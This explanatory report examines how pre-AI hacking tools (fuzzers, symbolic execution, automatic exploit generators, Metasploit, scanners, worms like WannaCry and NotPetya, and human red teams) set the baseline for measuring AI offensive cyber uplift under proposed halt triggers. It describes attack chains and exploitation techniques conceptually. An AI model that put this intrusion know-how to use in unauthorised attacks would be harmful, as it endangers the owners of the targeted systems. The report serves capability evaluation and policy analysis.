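# Existing hacking tools as the baseline for judging AI offensive cyber capability

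## What the comparison is and why a halt trigger needs one

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into computer systems without permission and then steal from or disrupt them. Governments and AI companies test AI systems for it, and some proposals for governing AI include a halt trigger, which is a stated condition that, when met, requires AI training or development to stop until further conditions hold. But attackers had automated much of their work before language models could help, using programs that search for flaws, toolkits of ready-made attacks and malware that spreads by itself. The baseline is what an attacker can achieve with such tools and with skilled people, but without the AI system being judged. The marginal uplift is the change in the attacker's success, speed, cost or scale when that system is added to the baseline.

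A rule that ignores the baseline can end up prohibiting something existing tools already do. *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024), from a group of AI scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), proposes a list of red lines for AI. One of them rules out any AI that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, had already done this in 2017. WannaCry and NotPetya were each a few hundred kilobytes of code with no adaptive logic, and *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) puts their combined damage at more than $14 billion. The red line does not cover these worms because they are not AI systems, but read literally, it would cover a language model that could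 only start a copy of one.

The same wording also covers a capability that would be new. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports that older worms could infect only machines open to the fixed set of attacks they carried, whereas a worm driven by AI can work out an attack for each machine it meets. Unlike the cyber line, the IDAIS line on weapons includes a comparison, since it says no AI system should "substantially increase" the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction. By 2026 the group was also using a comparison to express its cyber worry. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises a warning that, within a year, non-state actors with minimal technical capacity would gain access to certain cyberattack capabilities that only states had.

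### A simple intrusion, step by step

The 2017 breach of Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, involved no exotic technique and illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. It began with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use to break its security. This one was in Apache Struts, a framework for building web applications, and it let an attacker run commands on affected systems. A US government team publicly identified it on 8 March 2017. Two days later, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems for it, according to a passage of the official inquiry reprinted by SecureWorld, a security news site.

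To use the flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is an input or program that turns a vulnerability into control, access or damage. The Struts flaw was public, but Equifax had not patched it. If nobody able to fix the flaw had known about it, both the flaw and its exploit would have counted as zero-days. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry for *zero day attack* also ties the term to a previously unknown vulnerability.

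The House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018) describes what followed. On 13 May attackers installed web shells, small hidden programs that gave them remote control through the web server. They found a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords, used it to reach 48 unrelated databases, and ran about 9,000 queries on them to find personal data. According to eSecurity Planet's *Equifax One Year Later*, they then took the data out in small amounts over ordinary encrypted web connections so that it looked like normal traffic. The attack lasted 76 days and exposed the personal data of at least 145.5 million people, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Data Protection* (2018). This sequence, from first access to the attacker's final goal, is called the attack chain.

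The baseline includes people as well as programs. A script can scan for a known flaw and run a known exploit unattended, but until recently it took a person to read what turned up and choose the next move, for example by noticing that a stray file held passwords or working out which of 48 databases were worth querying. That person could be a criminal or a member of a red team, a group that an organisation hires to test its defences by attacking its systems. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes such an attack as simulated but reflecting real-world conditions.

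AI agents are the newer candidate for this work. UNIDIR (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute, defines an AI agent broadly, as an AI-based system or program that performs tasks autonomously. In current cyber research the term usually means a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it issues a command, reads the result and issues another. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that such systems can increasingly carry out attacks themselves, from reconnaissance to execution, where earlier software assisted a human attacker. If that is right, the appropriate comparison for an agent is sometimes a scanner and sometimes the person who used to run the scanner.

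### Marginal uplift as arithmetic

Fix an attacker, a target, a budget and a time limit, and say what counts as success. Then:

**marginal uplift = P(success with existing tools and AI) − P(success with existing tools alone)**

The number is meaningless if any of those conditions is left out. The table below uses invented figures for an attacker with $5,000 and one month to spend, whose target is a mid-sized company that has left a known flaw unpatched. Metasploit, which appears in the table, is a free exploitation framework, a toolkit that packages known exploits with the code to deliver and control them.

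| Attacker (all figures invented) | Compared with | Success without the new AI | Success with it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Web search only | 0.5% | 20% | 19.5 points | 40 |
| Beginner | Metasploit and its tutorials | 2% | 20% | 18 points | 10 |
| Beginner | Metasploit and last year's AI model | 17% | 20% | 3 points | 1.2 |
| Experienced criminal group | Metasploit and its own scripts | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 1.2 |
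| State team | Its own tools | 95% | 96% | 1 point | 1.0 |

A trigger set at 15 points would fire only in the first two rows, though the AI system is the same in every row. The first row compares the AI with web search alone, so if the beginner with the new AI also has Metasploit, the measured gain includes work done by Metasploit. The third row uses a rolling baseline, meaning whatever is available now, including AI models already released. A frozen baseline uses the tools available at a fixed past date, so the beginner's gain stays at 18 points however many similar models have come out since then.

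Dividing the two probabilities instead of subtracting them gives a ratio. Ratios suit rare and very costly events, where important differences can look negligible. A rise from 0.01% to 0.03% is only 0.02 percentage points, but it triples the probability. If the attack would cost its victims $10 billion, the expected loss per attempt rises from $1 million to $3 million. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), surveyed a small group of security experts and forecasters about a scenario in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits. In that scenario, their median probability of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Here too, the result depends heavily on the choice of attacker, since recent major worm attacks came from states, as GovAI notes, and states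 already had the skill.

The cost version holds the chance of success fixed and measures the cost of reaching it. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a criminal group needs $40,000 of labour for a 50% chance against one company, and $4,000 with AI. With $400,000, the group can attack 10 companies without AI and expect 5 breaches, or attack 100 with AI and expect 50. Its chance against any one company is still 50%, so a test that measures only success per attempt would show no uplift. That is a serious weakness if AI helps attackers mainly by making labour cheaper.

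Attack chains complicate the comparison, because an attacker has to get through every step. Say the chance of entry is 0.9, the chance of then finding usable passwords is 0.2, and the chance of removing the data unnoticed is 0.5. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of these, 0.09. An AI system that makes entry certain raises it to only 0.10, while one that lifts the password step to 0.6 raises it to 0.27. A middling score on a step where attackers usually fail can therefore add more to the chance of success than a superb score on a step they usually pass.

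### The marginal-risk framework

The idea came into AI policy through an argument about whether developers should publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked what additional risk these open models bring relative to closed models, older technologies or some other reference point. They gave no formula. They set out six steps for an analyst:

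1. Identify the threat: who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would carry out the misuse.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, given steps 2 and 3.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues used automated vulnerability detection as their worked example in cybersecurity. Under existing risk they listed Metasploit and fuzzers, programs that feed very many generated inputs to software and record those that make it fail. Defenders could run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one hole does not open everything. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated vulnerability detection with open models, and they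 concluded that the marginal risk was low. They also checked seven earlier misuse studies, across all subjects, against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete, though they said this did not make those studies wrong.

That conclusion dates from February 2024 and rests on the stated assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best detection tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. The method has held up better than the finding. The method's fifth step is easy to overlook, but it matters for the arithmetic above because both probabilities depend on what defenders do, and defenders can use AI too.

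Kapoor and colleagues say that the framework offers no way to weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits and does not cover "unknown unknowns". It is therefore not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model, and it is even less adequate for deciding whether to stop training one. An analyst who starts from a list of known threats will also tend to miss a kind of attack that nobody has tried.

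*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to cybersecurity as a whole. It defines marginal risks as threats that frontier AI introduces or amplifies beyond traditional attack methods. The paper divides attacks on systems into seven steps, from reconnaissance to the final objective, and grades AI's effect on each step and its sub-steps in four tiers: no demonstrated effect, demonstration in research papers, demonstration in real attacks, and large-scale real-world use. It found more AI involvement in the first two steps, reconnaissance and the preparation of malware and exploits, than in the middle steps. AI also appeared widely at the final step, but the paper warns that most incident reports disclose only the end result of an attack and leave AI's role unclear.

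These tiers are useful as a map, but they do not measure uplift. They record whether somebody has used AI for a step, and an attacker may use AI for a scan that an older scanner would have done just as well. The survey's capability findings are also out of date, because they rest on models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rarely solved expert-level challenges. Just Security, citing the security research firm Irregular, reports that frontier models scored near zero on expert-level offensive challenges until mid-2025 and 60% by late that autumn. To measure uplift, one would still need to know how people with conventional tools do on the same challenges. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most current evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools.

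### Two ways for a trigger to go wrong

Under a halt trigger, a specified finding about an AI system leads to an order to stop developing it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that in many proposals test results decide whether a developer may continue developing a model. Their own draft treaty would let a network of AI safety institutes pause development if the risks are unacceptable. Such a trigger can fire on an attack that was already possible, as when a model runs a scanner and a published exploit against an unpatched server. The halt is then very disruptive but adds little safety, because attackers keep the tools they had. A trigger can also miss new capabilities. If it requires a complete attack without human help, it will not fire on a model that cannot manage one but lets a beginner do an expert's work, or lets an expert attack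 a hundred companies with the resources needed to attack ten.

Tests of capability alone are prone to the first error. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. His claim about models that fail needs care, because a poor score may be the result of a poor test. Scholefield and colleagues also point out that changing the prompt can shift results significantly and that no set of tests can anticipate every harmful scenario.

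Much then depends on who has to prove what. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers a pause is justified, so development continues until someone demonstrates the danger. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, also cited in the review, would require developers to show affirmative evidence of safety, and IDAIS also puts the burden on developers. When uplift is unknown, as it usually is in cyber, training continues under the first rule and stops under the second. An absolute threshold, based only on what the AI system can do, would avoid having to measure the baseline every time. But whoever sets the threshold still has to decide how high it goes, and without some idea of the baseline they may choose a level that a worm had already reached in 2017.

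### What each kind of evidence can measure

Very little evidence measures both probabilities in the formula. Contests between fully automatic hacking systems measure how far software gets without human help. Comparing contests held years apart gives a rough view of what language models changed, although the rules and targets changed too. Tests that run AI systems and conventional tools on the same software hold the target fixed, but they mostly cover finding flaws, which is an early part of the attack chain. Even there, the number of flaws each tool finds doesn't show how much the AI added. If a fuzzer finds 30 flaws in a program and an AI system also finds 30, the AI may have added anywhere from none to 30, depending on how many flaws both found.

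Tests that compare AI agents with human hackers and red teams address the human half of the baseline. They measure whether an agent could replace a person, and at what cost, not how much better a person does with the agent's help. The most direct measure of that improvement is a randomized trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare their results. The result holds for the kind of people who took part, the tasks they attempted and the model they had.

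Records of real attacks show what attackers do with AI against real defences, but they include no comparable group of attackers who worked without it. Risk models are meant to fill that gap by combining estimates of attackers' numbers, skill and willingness into an expected loss. They are the only kind of evidence here that puts a figure on harm to society, but they rely more than the others on expert guesses.

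## What hacking tools and human red teams could do without AI models

Attack software that predates language models could do a lot unattended, but people had to prepare it and handle anything it was not built for. A convenient end date for this baseline is August 2023, when Google began using language models in its public bug-finding service (The Hacker News, 2024). Most of the tools below are older than that, and many are free.

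### How a fuzzer finds flaws

Modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means that they track which parts of a program each input reaches and build on the inputs that reach something new. The best known is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a state-of-the-art tool for over a decade according to Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*. Its successor is AFL++, and AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* sets out the loop. For a program that opens image files, it goes roughly like this:

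1. **Seed.** A person supplies a few valid images, which go into a queue.
2. **Mutate.** The fuzzer takes a file from the queue and changes it, for example by flipping bits, inserting extreme numbers, deleting a block or splicing in part of another file.
3. **Run.** It opens the changed file in the program, which carries extra code that records every jump from one block of instructions to another.
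4. **Keep.** If the run includes a jump that no earlier run made, the fuzzer adds the file to the queue. Otherwise it discards the file.
5. **Record crashes.** If the program crashes, the fuzzer stores the file that caused it. Then it returns to step 2.

Most mutations are useless, and the fourth step makes the loop effective. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an old description of the original AFL, reports a test on GNU patch, a small program. The starting file reached 156 blocks of code. Blind mutation, which keeps none of the mutated files, raised that to 228 over a comparable number of runs, while AFL's method reached 1,765.

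AFL normally tests a whole program. libFuzzer tests a single function inside a library, and syzkaller tests the kernel, the core of an operating system, by generating sequences of requests to it. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers such as libFuzzer and AFL++ continuously on open-source software. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in its first five months, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities.

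Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page gives the latest official count, from May 2025: over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. By then some of the work involved language models, so Google's August 2023 count of over 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs is a better baseline. The difference between the two counts does not measure what AI added, because ordinary fuzzing continued in the meantime. *Syzbot BoF* (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that the automated service that runs syzkaller on the Linux kernel has found more than 13,500 bugs since 2017. That figure covers bugs of every kind, many of which an attacker could not use. AFL and libFuzzer have no comparable official totals, and OSS-Fuzz's total includes many of their finds.

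Fuzzers need more human preparation than these totals suggest. Someone has to write a fuzz target, a short piece of code that passes the generated input to the function under test. SC Media calls this one of the most time-consuming manual steps in fuzzing. Syzkaller similarly needs descriptions of the kernel's interfaces. Vyukov (2018), in *syzbot dashboard*, told kernel developers that if syzkaller found no bugs in their part of the code, it was most likely not testing that part. Without a suitable target, a flaw can go unnoticed for a very long time. The Hacker News describes a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that had probably been there for two decades. According to Google, no existing human-written target could have exposed it.

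Even where a fuzzer reaches the code, it can be slow to find bugs. In *SyzRetrospector*, Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian found that a quarter of the kernel bugs they studied took more than 738 days to find. A basic fuzzer also detects only crashes and similar failures. It would miss a website flaw that lets a customer see somebody else's invoice by changing one digit in the web address, because nothing crashes.

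### Checks that random changes almost never pass

A fuzzer does well when a program checks its input in small steps. LLVM's *libFuzzer* documentation includes a toy program that crashes only on the text "HI!". A random three-byte input has a 1 in 16.8 million chance of matching. But the program checks one character at a time, so an input that starts with H reaches new code. The fuzzer saves that input and then only has to find the I by mutating it. The sample run makes most of its progress within 2,000 inputs.

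Now suppose that a program reads a four-byte number *x* from a file and continues to a vulnerable function only if:

**3*x* + 7 = 370,370,374**

Only one of the 4.3 billion possible values passes the check. The program takes the same path whether a wrong guess is off by one or by a billion, so coverage doesn't show which guesses are closer. At 1,000 runs a second, random guessing would take about 50 days on average. If the number had eight bytes, it would take about 5,000 years even at OSS-Fuzz's 2017 pace of 10 trillion inputs a day.

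Symbolic execution solves this by treating the input as an unknown in an equation. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, describe an engine that keeps two records for each path through a program: what each variable currently equals, and which conditions the input must satisfy to follow that path. In the example, it works as follows:

1. The engine replaces *x* with a symbol, α.
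2. When the program multiplies by 3 and adds 7, the engine records the result as 3α + 7.
3. At the check, the engine splits the path in two. One copy carries the condition 3α + 7 = 370,370,374, and the other carries the opposite condition.
4. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, returns α = 123,456,789 for the first copy. The engine writes that number into a file, and the file passes the check.

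The third step is the problem because each check on the input can double the number of paths. Forty independent checks can produce about 1.1 trillion paths, and a loop that makes one yes-or-no check on each byte of a 100-byte file can produce around 10³⁰. Baldoni and colleagues conclude that exhaustive symbolic execution is unlikely to scale beyond small applications. They also note that solvers struggle with some kinds of arithmetic and that real programs call outside code that the engine may not be able to follow. Nearly a decade later, *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) finds that the available techniques reduce this path explosion but don't solve it, and that constraint solving is still the main bottleneck.

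A practical compromise is to run the program on a real input, note the conditions along that one path, and use the solver to find inputs that reverse them one at a time. Microsoft's SAGE tool worked this way. According to Baldoni and colleagues, it found nearly 30% of the bugs that file fuzzing revealed during the development of Windows 7, after other methods had missed them. Microsoft also tried SAGE on a serious flaw in how Windows read animated cursors, which extensive ordinary fuzzing had missed and the company had patched in April 2007. Without being given the file format, SAGE took 7 hours and 36 minutes on a single processor core to turn a valid cursor file into one that triggered the flaw.

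Fuzzing and symbolic execution also work together. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) ran a fuzzer until it stopped making progress, used symbolic execution to find an input that got past the obstacle, and handed that input back to the fuzzer. On 126 small programs written for a hacking contest, fuzzing alone crashed 68 and symbolic execution alone crashed 16. Driller crashed 77, six more than the 71 crashed by at least one of the other two methods. The improvement was modest, and the programs were much smaller than a web browser.

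Stephens and colleagues wrote that automated tools tended to miss flaws deep in a program's logic, which human experts usually found by hand. This manual work is slow. Raff and colleagues report that reverse engineering one program, or working out what it does from its machine code, can take a researcher hours to months, and that a junior engineer may need up to three times as long as a senior one.

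### From a crash to a working exploit

A crash shows that a program has a bug but doesn't give the attacker control of the program. AFL++'s technical notes say that it is often unclear whether a crash is exploitable. To help with this, AFL generated more variants of the crashing input for a person to examine.

Researchers had automated the next step for simple cases by 2011. For example, a program might set aside 64 bytes for a name but copy in a name of any length. The extra bytes overwrite nearby memory, including the return address, which is where the processor continues when the current function ends. A fuzzer's random bytes send the processor somewhere meaningless, and the program crashes. An exploit generator treats those bytes as unknowns, much as in the equation above, and requires that the return address point to the attacker's code and that the code arrive in memory intact. Any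 input the solver finds that meets both conditions and still reaches the flaw is an exploit.

*AEG: Automatic Exploit Generation* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that examined 14 open-source projects and produced 16 working exploits, two of them for previously unknown flaws. Some of the same researchers later built Mayhem, which did similar work without source code and whose successor entered contests between machines. In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues had already generated exploits from security patches. Their method compared a program before and after a patch, located the check that the patch had added, and solved for an input that would fail it. It produced exploits for five Microsoft programs, 15 years before OSS-Fuzz began using language models.

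These systems depended on simple flaws and weak defences. Modern operating systems mark memory that holds data as non-executable, so the processor will not run code that an attacker has placed there. They also load parts of a program at random addresses. On a typical 64-bit Linux system, a shared library can start at any of about 268 million positions, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. Browsers and phone apps also run in a restricted environment. An attacker may therefore need one flaw to reveal an address, another to take control, and a third to escape that environment. Later generators could handle some of these steps, but building a reliable chain of exploits against a major browser or phone remained expert work. In 2019 Zerodium, a company that bought exploits, offered up to $2.5 million for a chain that would take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. It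 would have had little reason to offer that much if an automatic generator could do the job.

### What Metasploit and other attack tools automate

Most attackers do not need a new exploit, because many organisations leave old flaws unpatched. Metasploit, first released in 2003, gives them ready-made ones. Its collection received an exploit for the Struts flaw that let attackers into Equifax in March 2017, the same month in which the flaw became public. An operator who has found a vulnerable server selects the exploit, enters the server's address and chooses a payload, the code that will run after the break-in. Metasploit then does three things:

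- It sends the **exploit** in the form the vulnerable software expects.
- It delivers the **payload** and starts it.
- It manages the **session**, a connection through which the operator can run commands, copy files and reach other machines behind the first one.

The operator still has to choose an exploit that fits the exact software version, since a poor choice may crash the server and alert its owner. The operator also has to decide what to do with the session Metasploit opens. At Equifax, an attacker had to recognise the value of a file of passwords at this stage.

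Scanners find potential targets. A port scanner such as Nmap, available since 1997, finds the services a machine offers and tries to identify the software behind them. A vulnerability scanner such as Nessus then checks that software against a catalogue of known flaws. Scanning takes little time or equipment. In 2013, ZMap running on one computer with a fast connection could probe a given service on every public IPv4 address, about 3.7 billion of them, in under 45 minutes. Scan results include false alarms, and they usually rank flaws by general severity, without accounting for how important the affected machine is to its owner.

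Attackers had also combined these parts. Early versions of Metasploit included a command that launched every apparently suitable exploit against every machine found by a scan. In 2018, a free tool called AutoSploit did something similar with targets from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Such tools are crude and easy to detect, but using them takes almost no skill.

Once inside a company, an attacker usually wants more powerful accounts. BloodHound, a free tool released in 2016, collects data on users, groups and computers in a Windows network and draws the routes between them. If the attacker controls the account of Anna, who belongs to the help desk, and the help desk can control a server where an administrator is logged in, BloodHound displays a three-step route to the administrator's account. It can do this even in a network with tens of thousands of accounts. It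 finds only the kinds of connection it has rules for, so it would miss an administrator's password written in a meeting note.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, built Caldera, which carries out a series of attack steps by itself so that defenders can check whether they detect them. Each action in its library is a short script with stated requirements. One script might list the accounts on a machine, and Caldera then stores the account names as facts. A script that requires an account name and a password can run once Caldera has stored both. A planning component repeatedly picks the next action whose requirements are met, so the order of the attack can depend on what earlier steps found.

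Caldera is probably the closest older equivalent to an AI agent inside a network, since it too acts, reads the results and acts again. But a person normally installs its software on the first machine, so it skips the initial break-in. People also write the actions it can take and the rules it uses to extract information from the results. If a command returns text in an unexpected format, the rule may extract nothing, and Caldera has no general way to work out what the text means.

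### Worms that needed no operator

Slammer, a worm that appeared on 25 January 2003, attacked Microsoft's database software. It was only 376 bytes long and fitted in a single network packet, so an infected machine could send out copies without waiting for replies. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes Slammer had reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines, and it infected at least 75,000 in total. It destroyed no files, but its traffic clogged networks and disrupted cash machines and airline systems. The consultancy mi2g put the cost at about $1 billion in the first five days. *Fuzzing @ Microsoft* (Godefroid, 2019) puts the cost of Slammer and other worms of that period in the billions of dollars.

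WannaCry was a worm that spread automatically, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. The outbreak began on 12 May 2017, and by the end of that weekend Europol had counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries. The worm used EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers had published in April. Microsoft had released a patch in March. A researcher slowed the outbreak on its first day by registering a web address that the worm checked before doing damage. The risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated losses at $4 billion, but the attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransom.

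NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. Russian military hackers had taken control of the update system for M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used, and sent the malware out as an update. It spread with EternalBlue and a related exploit. It also extracted passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, so it could spread from one unpatched computer to many patched ones. Andy Greenberg (2018) reported in *Wired* that it brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds, and that a White House assessment put total damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk alone expected to lose up to $300 million.

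These damage figures are rough because they combine repair costs with estimates of lost business. Even if they are several times too high, attacks that ran without an operator caused hundreds of millions of dollars in losses long before AI agents existed.

People had done the hard parts beforehand. For Slammer, a researcher had found the flaw and published demonstration code, and someone else turned it into a worm six months after Microsoft's patch. For WannaCry, a state agency had developed the exploit, other people had leaked it, and the attackers added the ransom and spreading code. NotPetya took the most preparation. The security company ESET found that M.E.Doc updates had contained a hidden entry point as early as April, more than two months before the attack. The attackers also had to choose a company whose software would reach the right victims, break into that company and stay hidden.

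Slammer could infect only machines running the flawed database software, even if other machines had different weaknesses. Once it was released, its author could not easily stop it or direct it at a particular company. The worms are therefore a strong baseline for fast, indiscriminate damage but a weak one for a targeted theft like the Equifax breach.

### What a human red team adds

Red teams provide the best-documented view of skilled attackers at work, because their clients receive a report. In a full engagement, a red team tries to reach a goal, such as access to the payment system, without the client's security staff noticing. A scan or short penetration test is instead meant to find as many flaws as possible in an agreed set of systems.

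European Union rules for red-team tests of large financial firms require an active phase of at least 12 weeks. Before it starts, separate specialists study who might attack the firm and how. An outside testing team must have a manager with at least five years of experience and two or more testers with at least two years each. Firms rarely publish prices, but three people working full time for 12 weeks would work 180 days in total, so at an assumed $2,000 per person per day the testing alone would cost $360,000. A smaller job with two people for four weeks would cost $80,000 at the same rate. The main tools are often free or cost a few thousand dollars a year, so most of the money pays for people's time.

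A red team often starts with public information, looking up staff on professional networking sites and listing the company's internet-facing systems. It then decides whether a technical flaw or a deceptive email is the more promising way in. After gaining access to one machine, the testers set up a way to return to it, look for passwords and map routes to their goal. They may then wait for days so that their activity does not stand out. A small group at the client knows about the test and can stop it if something important is at risk.

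In 2022, a red team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attacked a large critical-infrastructure organisation with its permission. According to CISA's February 2023 account, the testers got in by sending tailored emails to selected employees, moved between the organisation's sites and came close to sensitive business systems. A multifactor authentication prompt kept them out of one of those systems. The organisation did not detect the intrusion, even when the testers tried to provoke a response. They used ordinary tools for much of this, including software that maps Windows networks.

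Testers still had to make several judgements themselves. They had to decide which employee was likely to answer a message and what kind of message would seem normal to that person. Inside the network, they had to tell a valuable system from an unimportant one with a similar name, guess how closely anyone was watching, and find another route when one failed. A legitimate team also has to judge whether an action could break something, since crashing an office computer may be acceptable but stopping a hospital system is not. Red teams are an imperfect stand-in for real attackers, because criminals can ignore the risk of damage and state attackers may have far more than 12 weeks.

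Defenders also rely on human judgement about what tools find. In July 2026, after nine years of automated reports from the fuzzer syzkaller, two kernel developers still disagreed about which bugs were worth fixing. One wanted the system to be more selective. The other, Handa (2026), objected in *Policy regarding linux-next only changes* that one minor bug can prevent the fuzzer from finding critical ones elsewhere.

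### Attack stages before AI

The table shows how far conventional tools had automated each stage of an attack by about August 2023. "Automated" means software could do the work once a person had set it up, and "assisted" means software did part of the work while a person made the decisions. The entries describe what was generally possible, and a well-funded state team may have had private tools that did more.

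| Stage | Automated | Only assisted | Still skilled human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Finding exposed machines and identifying their software | Collecting names, email addresses and leaked passwords | Choosing which people and systems to attack |
| Finding known flaws | Matching software versions against catalogues | Removing false alarms | Judging which flaw offers a useful way in |
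| Finding new flaws | Finding inputs that crash a program | Getting past complex checks with symbolic execution | Preparing fuzz targets; finding flaws in a program's logic |
| Writing exploits | Simple memory flaws with weak defences | Adapting a published exploit to another version | Reliable chains against well-defended software |
| Getting in | Running packaged exploits; trying common passwords | Sending deceptive emails from templates | Deceiving a particular person; compromising a supplier |
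| Staying in unnoticed | Keeping a remote session open | Disguising malware from antivirus software | Adapting to defenders who are actively looking |
| Moving through the network | Reusing stolen passwords; spreading through a known flaw | Mapping routes between accounts and machines | Using unexpected clues; finding another route after a failure |
| Reaching the goal | Encrypting or wiping every machine within reach | Searching for and copying files | Recognising valuable data; manipulating unfamiliar systems |
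| Running the whole attack | Worms with fixed methods | Caldera's sequences of prepared actions | Planning and adjusting an attack on a particular organisation |

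## Contests between fully automatic hacking systems, 2016 to 2025

A cyber reasoning system finds, exploits and patches flaws without human help, so it has to combine the separate tools described above. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has held two contests for such systems. The first took place in 2016, before language models were useful for this work, and the second was designed around them.

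### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The final of the Cyber Grand Challenge took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Davidson, who worked on one of the finalist systems, reports in *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (2017) that 104 teams entered and seven qualified. DARPA gave each finalist a supercomputer and cut the machines off from the outside world. According to Communications of the ACM, a disc-changing robot was the only data link, and the teams watched from a lounge and could not intervene. The game ran for 96 rounds in just over nine hours.

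The systems received programs that were new to them, as machine code without the source. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA had made for the contest. DECREE had only seven system calls (requests a program can make to the operating system), such as receiving data, sending data or asking for memory, while Linux has more than 300. In most rounds, each team ran its own copies of 15 programs and attacked the other teams' copies. Teams could patch their own copies but had to keep them working. An attack counted if it crashed a rival's program while controlling the address of the next instruction, or if it read four bytes from a secret page of memory.

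For each program in each round, the score was:

**100 × availability × security × evaluation**

The availability score ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program still worked at a reasonable speed. The security score was 2 if no rival had broken into the program and 1 if any had. The evaluation score measured attacks, rising from 1 to 2 with the number of rivals the system had broken into. A perfect round was worth 400 points, but a system that broke its own program scored zero, however well it attacked.

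Multiplying the three scores made patching risky. Suppose a patch slows a program enough to cut its availability to 0.8. The total score rises from 100 to 160 if the patch stops rivals who are exploiting the flaw, but falls from 200 to 160 if nobody else has found it. Installing a patch also took the program offline for a round. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) includes leaving a vulnerable program unpatched among the choices the systems had to handle.

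Brumley's company, ForAllSecure, built the winner, Mayhem. Mayhem ran a fuzzer called Murphy alongside a symbolic executor, and the two exchanged promising inputs through a shared database. Brumley explained in a blog post quoted by Defense One (2016) that each made up for the other's weaknesses. When either found a way to take control of a program, Mayhem could turn it into an attack. Mayhem could also patch the program, either by inserting a jump to a safety check just before the suspicious code or by rebuilding the whole program with the check included.

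### Would doing nothing have won?

The table combines the final scores with Davidson's ranking of the systems on each part of the formula. The idle system is hypothetical.

| System | Score | Attack rank | Defence rank | Availability rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| *Idle system* | *258,500* | – | – | – |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
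| Rubeus | 251,759 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Mayhem had the second-worst attack and the second-worst defence, but it won because it was the best at keeping its programs running. fuzyll (2016), a security specialist who reanalysed DARPA's raw data, found that Mayhem did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds because it was taking too long to receive data. In every round from 71 to 94 it scored exactly what an idle system would have scored, but its earlier lead was large enough for it to win.

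That led fuzyll to ask what a system that did nothing would have scored. Its programs would always have been available, so it would have received 200 points for each program that nobody exploited and 100 for each that somebody did. Its total of 258,500 points would have taken third place and $750,000, and Mayhem scored only 4.5% more.

The idle score may be somewhat too high because, as fuzyll points out, some attacks may have arrived after every rival had patched. Such attacks would have scored nothing but still worked on an unpatched program. The calculation also assumes that the organisers' round-by-round scores are correct. The idle score is still a useful baseline, and it shows how little most of these systems gained by attacking and patching. *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) reports that the machines exploited only 20 of the contest's 87 vulnerable programs, so leaving a program alone was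 a good strategy.

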